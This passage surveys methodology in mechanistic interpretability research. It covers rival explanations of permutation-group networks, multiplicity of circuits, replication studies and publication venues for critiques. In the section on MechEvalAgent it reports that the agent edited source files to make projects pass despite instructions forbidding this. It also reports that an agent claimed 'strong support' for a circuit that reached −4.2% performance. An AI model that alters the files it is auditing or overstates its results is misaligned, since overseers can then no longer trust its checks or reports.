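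Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the latents in one model. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the latent. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, one latent made no difference and another cut accuracy from 26.7% to 10.0%. Their abstract describes the effect on test scores as minimal, but several of these drops are large. The drops do not show that the latents represent reasoning, since a strong enough push along almost any direction can damage a model's answers.

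*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* shares five of its six authors with a 2025 paper on reasoning features by Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues cite that 2025 paper and use an autoencoder from it for one of their models. But Galichin and colleagues picked latents by their activity on a list of reasoning words. Ma and colleagues picked theirs by comparing whole texts, so their results cast doubt on the general approach but don't directly test the latents named in the 2025 paper.

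## Disputing the mechanism: when two papers explain the same network differently

A random control can show that a method responds to something a network has learned, but not which of two explanations of the learned computation is right. Three papers on very small networks show how hard it can be to choose between explanations, even when researchers understand the task completely and can test every possible input.

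The task is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of objects. Three objects have six permutations. Applying one and then another always gives one of the six, and each has a permutation that undoes it, so they form a group. The three papers mostly study S5, the group of 120 permutations of five objects. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and must output their product ab, the result of applying b and then a.

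The networks have one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron i has a learned number lᵢ(a) for every possible first input, rᵢ(b) for every second input and uᵢ(c) for every answer. The score of answer c is

score(c) = w(c) + Σᵢ uᵢ(c) · ReLU(lᵢ(a) + rᵢ(b))

where w(c) is a constant and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An explanation has to account for these learned numbers.

### Multiplying matrices

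In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each member a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the group of permutations of three objects, one representation uses the 3×3 matrices that shuffle the entries of a vector. The trace of such a matrix, the sum of its diagonal, is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. It is 3 for the permutation that changes nothing, 1 for a swap and 0 for a permutation that moves all three.

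The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. For the right answer the two cancel out, which gives the largest possible trace.

The Fourier strategy that researchers had found for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in their main network. One assigns each permutation +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The other, called the standard representation, uses 4×4 matrices. The traces of these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the ρ(ab) part of the standard representation from the hidden activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than guessing (about 4.8). Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts made no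 difference.

The multiplication step had the weakest support. In the neurons linked to the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, and the paper's detailed explanation of how ReLUs could do the multiplication covers only one-dimensional representations.

### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. Their explanation relies on sorting permutations into classes called cosets. With three objects, one can sort the six permutations by where they send the object in place 1, or by which object they move into place 2. Either way, there are three cosets of two permutations each.

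A neuron can use both sortings to test whether ab, which applies b first, moves the object in place 1 to place 2. Give places 1, 2 and 3 the values −2, 0 and 2. Let r(b) be minus the value of the place where b sends the object in place 1, and let l(a) be the value of the place from which a moves an object to place 2. The neuron adds r(b) and l(a). If the two places match, the sum is zero and ab makes the move. If b sends the object to place 3 but a moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. ReLU turns this into 0, but a second neuron with the signs reversed outputs 4.

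When either neuron is active, its output weights lower the score of every answer that moves the object from place 1 to place 2. With such neurons for all nine combinations of start and finish, the right answer is the only one whose score is never lowered.

Stander and colleagues got the idea from a neuron whose inputs took only a few distinct values. They then checked every neuron against all 156 subgroups of S5, each of which gives its own cosets, using

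C = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (total variance)

Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, the permutations of six objects, more than 99.2% of neurons had a C below 1 for some subgroup, and most had a C below 0.000001. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

The main observation against the first account was that neurons' inputs were constant on cosets, which matrix multiplication does not explain. Stander and colleagues also found no sign of matrix multiplication or of the lookup tables, except for the representation with values +1 and −1. The output weights of neurons that shared a coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, even though these neurons often involved the same representation.

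Most of the earlier evidence fits the coset explanation equally well. In the three-object example, an answer c gets fewer penalties the more objects it moves to the same places as ab does. This number is the trace of the 3×3 matrix for abc⁻¹. Both algorithms therefore favour the same answers, so a match between the network's scores and the traces cannot distinguish them.

The dispute seems to have been friendly. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of causing offence.

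### A third explanation

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described individual neurons correctly, but that neither had explained how the neurons work together. (Wilson Wu, the first author, is not the Zhengxuan Wu who led the reply on subspace patching.)

With three objects, their account starts from an equilateral triangle with one object at each corner. Every permutation of the objects is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix can carry out. For S5, the corners become five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that the matrices permute in this way a ρ-set. Each neuron has a pair of corners, p and q, and all neurons in the circuit share a direction d. Up to scaling, the weights are

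l(a) = p·ρ(a)d, r(b) = −d·ρ(b)q, u(c) = −p·ρ(c)q

The neuron's total input is therefore d·(ρ(a⁻¹)p − ρ(b)q). Both terms in the brackets are corners. When ab moves corner q to corner p, the two terms are equal, so the input is zero and the neuron stays inactive.

This is a coset neuron specified in more detail. Stander and colleagues did not say which values the neuron should assign to the cosets, and a poor choice would give sums near zero for many wrong pairs. The formula sets these values to the positions of the corners along d. It also fixes the output weights, which the coset account barely constrained, and shows what the ReLUs do, which the matrix account did not.

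It also explains a puzzling result from the first paper. S5 has two representations with 4×4 matrices, and the networks learned one much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the common representation needs 25 neurons and the rare one needs 100.

### Turning explanations into guarantees

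Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation, and return a share of inputs on which the network is certain to be right. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false. The method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find a lower limit for the idealised network's margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one.
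3. Find an upper limit for how much the real network's gap can fall short of the idealised one.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible shortfall.

If the idealised network scores the right answer 10 and the best wrong answer 6, the margin is 4. If the shortfall can be at most 3, the network is guaranteed to give the right answer. If it could be as large as 5, the network may still be right, but the program cannot prove it.

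Testing all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation has to make the proof faster. With ρ-sets, the idealised network has the same margin for every pair, and the program needs to run it only once. These are the averages for 100 networks trained on S5:

| What the program uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, tests every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
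| Cosets | 0% | – |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, only the 55 networks that fit the explanation on inspection | 91.7% | – |

This makes rival explanations comparable by measuring them all on guaranteed accuracy and time. A vague explanation has no advantage, because the program must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves unspecified.

The 0% for cosets is still weak evidence against that account. Turning an informal explanation into a program requires judgement, and Wu and colleagues, who wrote the coset program, had a rival explanation. They acknowledge that some of the program's worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong. To make the test fairer, they also trained networks without the constant w(c), which Stander and colleagues had not discussed, but the coset program still proved nothing.

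The ρ-set account also fails for many networks. In 45 of the 100, the neurons did not share a direction or some pairs of vectors were missing, and judging by the averages, the guarantees for these networks were about zero. Both earlier descriptions of single neurons held in every network. Wu and colleagues found the exceptions because their proofs failed, but a good average score on some other test might have hidden them.

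The method is hard to extend to language models. Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how far sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins can deviate from language models, but only one layer at a time and for small changes to given sentences.

### Interventions that support a false explanation

Stander and colleagues had also tested their account by altering the networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 under addition has only trivial subgroups, so the coset explanation cannot apply. The table shows average accuracy over 128 networks in each study.

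| Change to the network | S5 | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change has the same kind of effect on both sets of networks, so the tests could not have distinguished cosets from whatever the second set does. Stander and colleagues had taken one of these results as evidence against matrix multiplication, because the loss fell when they replaced ReLU with absolute value. Wu and colleagues explain the drop more simply. ReLU(x) equals (x + |x|)/2, and the x/2 parts cancel across the ρ-set circuit, so the replacement roughly doubles the useful signal.

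Later work complicates this control. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, and that this links them to the coset circuits in permutation networks. If so, a looser coset account might apply even modulo 53. Representations also remain central to the theory, as in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), which starts with modular addition and extends to groups where the order of multiplication matters.

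### Counting the explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations of one network can pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

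The researchers searched for explanations of the network in two ways. First, they listed circuits, meaning parts of the network that get every answer right on their own, and looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. Second, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps with 100% interchange accuracy. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

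When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

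These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in a network as two incompatible explanations, and a circuit with a harmless extra connection can count as a new circuit. The more serious finding is that two different algorithms each matched the same network perfectly. It is unclear how far this applies to large models. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, but those layers were only three neurons wide.

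They suggest two responses. Researchers can accept several explanations if each predicts or controls the network well enough for its purpose. Méloux and colleagues think the subspace patching dispute was resolved this way. Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The accuracy proofs are strict in this way, since any unexplained weights weaken the guarantee, but two explanations could still both give good guarantees.

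### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens from five Pythia models, using the same extraction method throughout but varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

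As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss small effects or differences inside a component, but the result is good evidence that two circuits can look different without being different mechanisms.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the extraction method across 15,840 combinations of settings, using GPT-2 Small and a task in which the model must supply the right name. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement, like those a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and the layers containing most of it. Two randomly chosen circuits gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in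 early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

The circuits also behaved differently. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. But many of these circuits may be poor explanations. One of the four scores used to accept circuits rejected only 13 of 3,960 combinations, and the circuits it accepted made up 52% of those in the results. Circuit size also varied widely. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, disagreement fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. That is still a lot of disagreement for anyone relying on a single circuit, though the result comes from one model and one task.

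### Auditing the assumptions

Lin and Liu, whose May 2026 position paper includes the audit of ten well-known papers, want authors to say what must be true for their explanation to be the right one. They borrow the idea of identification from econometrics, where researchers state the assumptions under which their data support a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway.

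Besides looking for test scores used in place of assumptions, they coded each of the ten papers on three other questions:

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| What does the abstract claim? | Two make explicit causal claims without a basis for identification, eight make implicit ones |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None has a dedicated section, six discuss them partly, four do not state them |
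| Is there a test that could refute the claim? | None has a full test, three have a partial one, seven have none |

In the follow-up on 30 papers, two people independently coded each abstract. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.56 on the type of claim and 0.52 on refutability, but only 0.26 on whether a paper stated its assumptions. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how they resolved disagreements. They argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because clearly stated assumptions would be easy to recognise. It could equally mean that the coding rules are vague. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised, although Wang and colleagues' paper came out first.

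Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, authors would list their assumptions and explain, for each one, what evidence would count against it and how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions with real content.

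For the permutation networks, the first paper would have had to state its assumption that only matrix multiplication could produce the observed scores and ablation results. Stander and colleagues showed that cosets could produce much the same evidence. Reviewers would have known to question the assumption if it had been written down, but someone would still have had to think of cosets.

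## Replicating an interpretability result

Finding a rival explanation takes a new idea. Replicating a result mostly takes patience, because the question is whether the result comes back when someone else runs the experiment, and how much of the setup can change before it disappears. A thorough replication has five steps:

1. List the paper's claims as separate, testable statements.
2. Rerun the released code on the original data.
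3. Rebuild the experiment from the written description, without the code.
4. Vary the random seed, the model and the prompts.
5. Report which claims survived, one by one.

### Listing the claims and rerunning the code

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what language models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they know. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, replicated the study and began by reducing it to four claims:

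- The model encodes the true answer at the subject ("iPhone") and the false one at the place where the false answer appears ("Google").
- Attention layers do more than MLPs to decide which answer wins.
- A few attention heads largely settle the outcome, mainly by promoting or suppressing copying.
- These patterns hold in both GPT-2 Small and the larger Pythia 6.9B.

The original code was public but spread across several branches of a repository, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked. Dotsinski and colleagues also fixed coding errors that had made results differ from the published ones.

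Dotsinski and colleagues then checked the data. Ortu and colleagues had written that they kept only prompts for which the model gives the true answer when nothing contradicts it. This filter matters because a model that hasn't stored who made the iPhone has no fact to compete with the copying. Pythia gave the true answer on 9,137 of its 10,000 prompts, but GPT-2 Small did so on only 5,179 of its 10,000. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 Small and 10,697 for Pythia.

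Most of the findings still held after the correction. In GPT-2 Small, a single attention layer contributed at most about 1.3 to the false answer's lead, and a single MLP at most about 0.7. The main intervention multiplies by five the attention from the last token to the false answer in two heads. Ortu and colleagues had reported that this raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%, and the replication found a rise from 5% to 46%.

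Dotsinski and colleagues call this intervention "ablation", which usually means removing something. In places they also describe the two heads as favouring the false answer, which can't be right, because strengthening the heads produced more true answers. The heads must suppress copying, as both papers say elsewhere.

### Rebuilding without the code

Dotsinski and colleagues worked from the original code throughout, so any mistake in it that they missed would have carried over into their results. Rebuilding the experiment from its description avoids this and, as Hughes (2026) points out in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, also shows what the description leaves out.

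*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of an AI research agent's study of how a model predicts acronyms. The first agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its proposed circuit. A second agent redid the study from the plan and the instructions, without seeing the report, and got 0.72. The first agent's code had used only the first 20 examples, which its report did not mention. The higher correlation casts no new doubt on the circuit, but rerunning the original code would presumably have returned 0.66 again without revealing the omission.

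### Changing the model, the prompts and the seed

The random seed matters most when a method involves training. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds can share fewer than half their latents, so a claim about one latent needs to be checked across several training runs. Ortu and colleagues did not train anything, so Dotsinski and colleagues varied the model and the prompts instead of the seed.

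In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, they found only one head that strongly favoured copying. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. They could not tell whether this model spreads the task over more heads or the logit lens, which they used to find the heads, misses the important ones.

They also replaced the word "Redefine" at the start of the prompt, and in a separate test turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). These are some of the results for GPT-2 Small:

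| Prompt | True answers, normal model | True answers, two heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Fact Check" | 3.4% | 32.1% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question therefore had about as much effect as strengthening the heads. The original prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, which encourages copying, so the balance between the two mechanisms depends partly on the wording.

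The 94.0% overstates the improvement because the percentages leave out every response that was neither the true answer nor the false one. With the heads strengthened, 1,403 of the 4,329 question prompts produced such a response. True answers rose from 49.8% to 63.5% of all prompts, while copied answers fell much further, from 2,171 to 175. This fits the original claim that the heads suppress copying rather than help the model recall the fact.

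The topic of the prompts also mattered. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or electronics, and product names such as "Microsoft Office 2007" often contain the answer. When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and strengthened the same two heads, true answers outnumbered false ones in only three categories, all about technology or vehicles. They suspect that the subject seemed important in the original study because it so often contained the answer.

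The replicators say they sorted the original 10,000 prompts by topic. GPT-2 Small gets nearly half of these prompts wrong even without a contradiction, so some of the difference between topics may come from facts the model never learned. A second dataset with other topics gave similar results, but only 228 of its prompts passed the filters.

Other work also suggests that heads may not keep their roles when the prompt changes. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) stress-tests claims about what particular heads do. It reports that a tested head could be necessary for a behaviour, carry the relevant information and repair the behaviour on the same prompt, yet not transfer the computation cleanly to a different prompt.

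### Reporting each claim separately

The results for the four claims are mixed:

| Claim | Rerun on the original models | New models and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| True answer at the subject, false answer where it appears | Holds for the false answer; for the true answer, only in early layers of GPT-2 Small | The subject matters little when its name does not contain the answer |
| Attention layers matter more than MLPs | Reproduced | Llama's layers show little activity before about layer 23 |
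| A few heads settle the outcome | Reproduced | Weak in Llama, and dependent on wording and topic in GPT-2 Small |
| Same patterns in both models | Mostly reproduced | Only partly true of Llama |

In their abstract, Dotsinski and colleagues say they reproduced the findings on where the model holds the two answers. But in the main text, they say that neither their results nor the original ones seem to support the claim that the true answer is stored at the subject. Anyone who reads only the abstract will get the wrong impression of the first claim.

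### The reproducibility challenge and TMLR

Replications are hard to publish at conferences because reviewers look for novelty. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) gives them a separate route to publication. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR in 2018 as a small experiment in which participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and described what happened. Several university courses adopted it, including one at the University of Amsterdam, where most of Dotsinski's group were students.

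Papers from the challenge's early editions appeared in ReScience, an open journal for replications in computational science. In 2023, the challenge moved to TMLR, which has more standing in machine learning. The challenge held its first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025. Over the years, the organisers came to favour papers that test how far a claim extends, rather than only report whether it is reproducible.

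TMLR marks some accepted papers with a reproducibility certification, and the challenge relies on this label. But the label does not always mean that a paper replicates someone else's work. TMLR gave it to an original study of planning with world models in May 2026 (TMLR, 2026), to a survey of robotics research a week later, and in June to a paper on planting backdoors in CLIP, a model that links images and text. Counting certifications would therefore overstate how many replications the journal publishes.

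### The NeurIPS 2026 track

The challenge is an official NeurIPS track for the first time this year. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets these rules:

- TMLR must first accept the paper, either as it is or with minor revisions. The challenge's committee then does a light check that it suits the track.
- The paper must examine work published at top machine learning conferences or journals from 2025 onwards. Confirmations, partial replications and failures are all welcome.
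- Authors can register interest while TMLR is still reviewing the paper, nominate it after acceptance, or have a TMLR area chair nominate it. The soft deadline for registering interest was 4 June 2026, and TMLR's decision had to be in by 30 September.
- Authors present in Sydney only, although NeurIPS also has sites in Atlanta and Paris this year. They cannot present the same paper in another NeurIPS track.
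- The papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. They remain TMLR papers.
- NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing the code, but does not require it.

The call gives two conflicting eligibility rules. One requires TMLR to have accepted the paper between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026, and the other requires authors to have submitted it in that period. The announcement contains the same conflict, with the submission rule in its instructions and the acceptance rule in its list of dates. A paper submitted in May 2025 and accepted that August would be eligible only under the acceptance rule.

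The limit on publication years matters more for interpretability. It excludes replications of the 2024 ICLR paper on subspace patching, the 2023 papers on permutation networks and every paper in the attention dispute. Dotsinski and colleagues' work would not qualify either, because the paper they replicated appeared in 2024. A replication of Heap and colleagues' study of random transformers would qualify because that study appeared at ICLR in 2026. The limit directs effort to claims that people may still be building on, but interpretability researchers still build on many older ones. Replications of older papers can still be published in TMLR, but without a place at the conference.

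NeurIPS was due to notify authors on 7 October. There seems to be no public count of accepted papers, so it is unclear how many concern interpretability. NeurIPS counts reproducibility among its core tracks and guarantees one registration for each accepted paper. The reproducibility track is for replications, and a separate proposal would create a conference track for refutations.

### Checking interpretability research with an AI agent

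A careful replication takes people days or weeks, which is one reason they are rare. Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system based on the coding agent Claude Code, to automate part of the work. It reads a project's report, plan, code and data, and gives a pass or fail on each item of a checklist with three parts:

- For coherence, it checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report justifies its choices and gives measures of uncertainty.
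- For reproducibility, it runs the code. An agent in a fresh session also redoes the study without seeing the report, and another agent compares the two sets of results, allowing numbers to differ by up to 5%.
- For generalizability, it looks for at least one new model and one new input on which the finding holds.

The test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an AI agent had replicated known results, and in another ten an agent had explored open questions. The last ten were code repositories by human researchers, including the one for ROME, a method for editing facts in language models. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed every time.

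More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Such figures are bound to be high when the checklist is long. A project with a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent checks has a 65% chance of failing at least one. Some of the reproducibility checks, such as whether a block of code repeats another, have little to do with whether a result can be reproduced. Average pass rates are more informative, at 78.9% for the human repositories and about 75% for the agents' projects.

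Some failures were serious. One human-written repository had no code for two experiments in its paper. In another, a notebook would not open because of a syntax error. An agent replicating the study of how GPT-2 Small picks the right name wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, though the circuit alone achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance.

Three of the paper's authors independently applied the same checklist, one to each project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of items for the replications and 80.5% for each of the other two groups. Versions that could not run the code agreed only about 45% of the time, mostly because they marked too many items as failed.

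Agreement above 80% is weaker evidence than it seems. The checklist has roughly 20 items per project, or about 600 in all, and the human experts found 87 failures. If each failure was one item, an evaluator that passed every item would have agreed with the experts about 85% of the time. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures, which is more informative because an evaluator that passed every item would have found none.

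MechEvalAgent also reported 51 failures that the experts had not. Many of these failures are probably real, since the experts rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but the experts were rating their own system. Some reflect different readings of the checklist. On repeated code, for example, the system and the experts agreed only 30–40% of the time. The experts found 20 problems that the system missed, including a reported average that came from a single task.

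The system took under half an hour on most of the agents' projects and about an hour on human ones, which took the experts 3.35 hours on average. In early runs, however, it sometimes edited source files to justify passing a project, although its instructions forbade this, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. Its test of generalizability is also lenient, since one successful example is enough. The claim about specialised heads in GPT-2 Small could pass on a prompt about cars even if it failed on most other topics.

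### Audits of whole conferences

Larger audits cover machine learning in general. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an agentic system to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. 87 papers had released code, but only 8 had code that the system could find for every result it traced. The system reported 609 discrepancies, and eleven researchers who checked 120 of them judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. That error rate is low, and the check did not depend on a checklist whose items mostly pass. However, the system mainly inspects code, so it can find a mismatch between paper and code without showing that the result is wrong.

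Rerunning experiments is much more expensive. SAI, a company that Bai's co-author Chenhao Tan helped found, tried to reproduce all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI completed 105 reproductions at a median cost of about $8,900 each. Only eight papers had more than 80% of their claims reproduced. Common causes of failure included missing files, broken software dependencies and withdrawn public models. A low score therefore often means that nobody could test the claim, not that it is false.

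Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, organised a public challenge on ICML 2026 papers with the research site AlphaXiv. Participants used coding agents, and in *Reproducing ICML 2026* Hugging Face instructs the agents to attempt an independent reproduction even when a paper has no code. Under Hugging Face's scoring rules, a full refutation of a claim earned two points, the same as a full reproduction, while a small-scale reproduction earned one. The equal scores remove the usual reason to prefer a confirmation, though the rules still reward a firm verdict over "unclear".

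In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and found at least one refuted or contested claim in 23%. Different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and later review overturned some of the refutations. Authors also confirmed several problems and began correcting them. A refutation reported by a project this large is best treated as a reason to examine the claim more closely.

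Agents are getting better at replicating papers. Hughes trained a model called Faraday for this task, and with only 27 billion parameters it outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not trained on. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) covers claims that specify a number, such as an error below 5%. Many interpretability claims are harder to check because someone must first restate them as measurable predictions.

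### A proposal for standard audits

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to develop a shared way of auditing experiments. Their main example is the dispute over permutation networks, which took a third paper to sort out. They propose three things:

- A public platform would collect replications, failed experiments, small corrections and criticism, which are now spread over forum posts, chat servers and social media. People could add to a discussion at any time after publication and get credit for partial work.
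- Researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates. Early examples are to run a method on random models and to repeat patching experiments with several sets of prompts.
- An automated system would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the system would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert the people following them.

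The third proposal would help readers find every paper that relies on a disputed inference. They had no easy way to do this after Hase and colleagues showed that successful edits provide little evidence of where a model stores a fact. But someone would have to record the dependencies correctly, and authors often leave their assumptions unstated. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace the dependencies while people check the results.

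Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements. The platform is still a proposal and would depend on volunteers. They hope to attract volunteers partly by letting them build a public record of their reviews. Second Look Research, a group they mention, already aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety papers and collect them in one place.

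## Choosing where to publish a critique

Critics need to reach the people who read the original paper. They can submit replications to TMLR and, this year, to a NeurIPS track. Critics who accept a paper's numbers but dispute what they mean have to compete with ordinary papers or publish somewhere less formal.

| Channel | Who referees it | Can the criticised authors answer? | Will readers of the original see it? | Can others cite it? |
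|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Anonymous reviewers and an area chair | Only in a paper or post of their own | Only if they search for later work | Yes, as a refereed paper |
| Workshop paper | The workshop's reviewers | In person, if they attend | Rarely | Yes, but it carries less weight |
| Preprint | Nobody | In a preprint of their own | Only if they search for later work | Yes |
| Public comment on OpenReview | Nobody | Yes, on the same page | Only if they open the review page | By link |
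| Forum post | Nobody beforehand, readers afterwards | Yes, in the comments | If the original is on the same forum | By link |
| Invited comment | An editor or the original authors | Yes, beside the comment | Yes, if it appears with the paper | Yes, sometimes with its own entry |
| Journal comment | Editors, usually with referees | Usually, in a published reply | Usually, if the journal links the two | Yes |

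### Refereed papers

A conference paper carries the most prestige, but critiques may be harder to get through review. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that many reviewers have no interest in the criticised work and that a few have ties to it. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal.

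Conflict-of-interest rules only partly protect a critic. NeurIPS asks people to declare shared employers, family ties, advisers and recent co-authors. The list does not include having one's own work criticised, though people can declare other conflicts that would make a review unfair. The criticised authors could therefore referee the critique. Submissions must also be anonymous, which is awkward if part of the evidence is a signed exchange with those authors.

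In 2026, NeurIPS let authors label a submission "Negative Results" if its main contribution was understanding a negative result. This label suits a critique that explains why a method fails, but according to the conference handbook, the bar is high.

TMLR is probably a better fit for a narrow critique because it accepts papers of modest significance, provided that the evidence supports the claims and some of its readers would be interested. It aims to reach a decision in about nine weeks. But according to Schaeffer and colleagues, one critic there had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers.

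Other journals have a standard procedure for comments on papers they have published. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a 2007 comment in which Loosli and Canu reran some of the experiments in a paper on support vector machines and got partly contradictory results. This procedure is little help with most interpretability papers, because they appear at conferences.

### Workshops and forums

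Workshops accept shorter and less finished work. The 2018 NeurIPS workshop *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* invited papers of one to four pages on bad practices, unjustified assumptions and negative results. It also accepted one- or two-page propositions to start online debates before the meeting. The organisers wanted criticism of common practices rather than of particular people, and warned that the workshop was "not a venue for settling scores". They posted accepted papers on the workshop's website, where readers of a criticised paper were unlikely to find them.

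A critique that has appeared as a preprint or workshop paper can still be submitted to ICLR or TMLR, provided the workshop had no formal proceedings. Makelov and colleagues published their critique of subspace patching first as a forum post, then as a preprint, and then as a conference paper.

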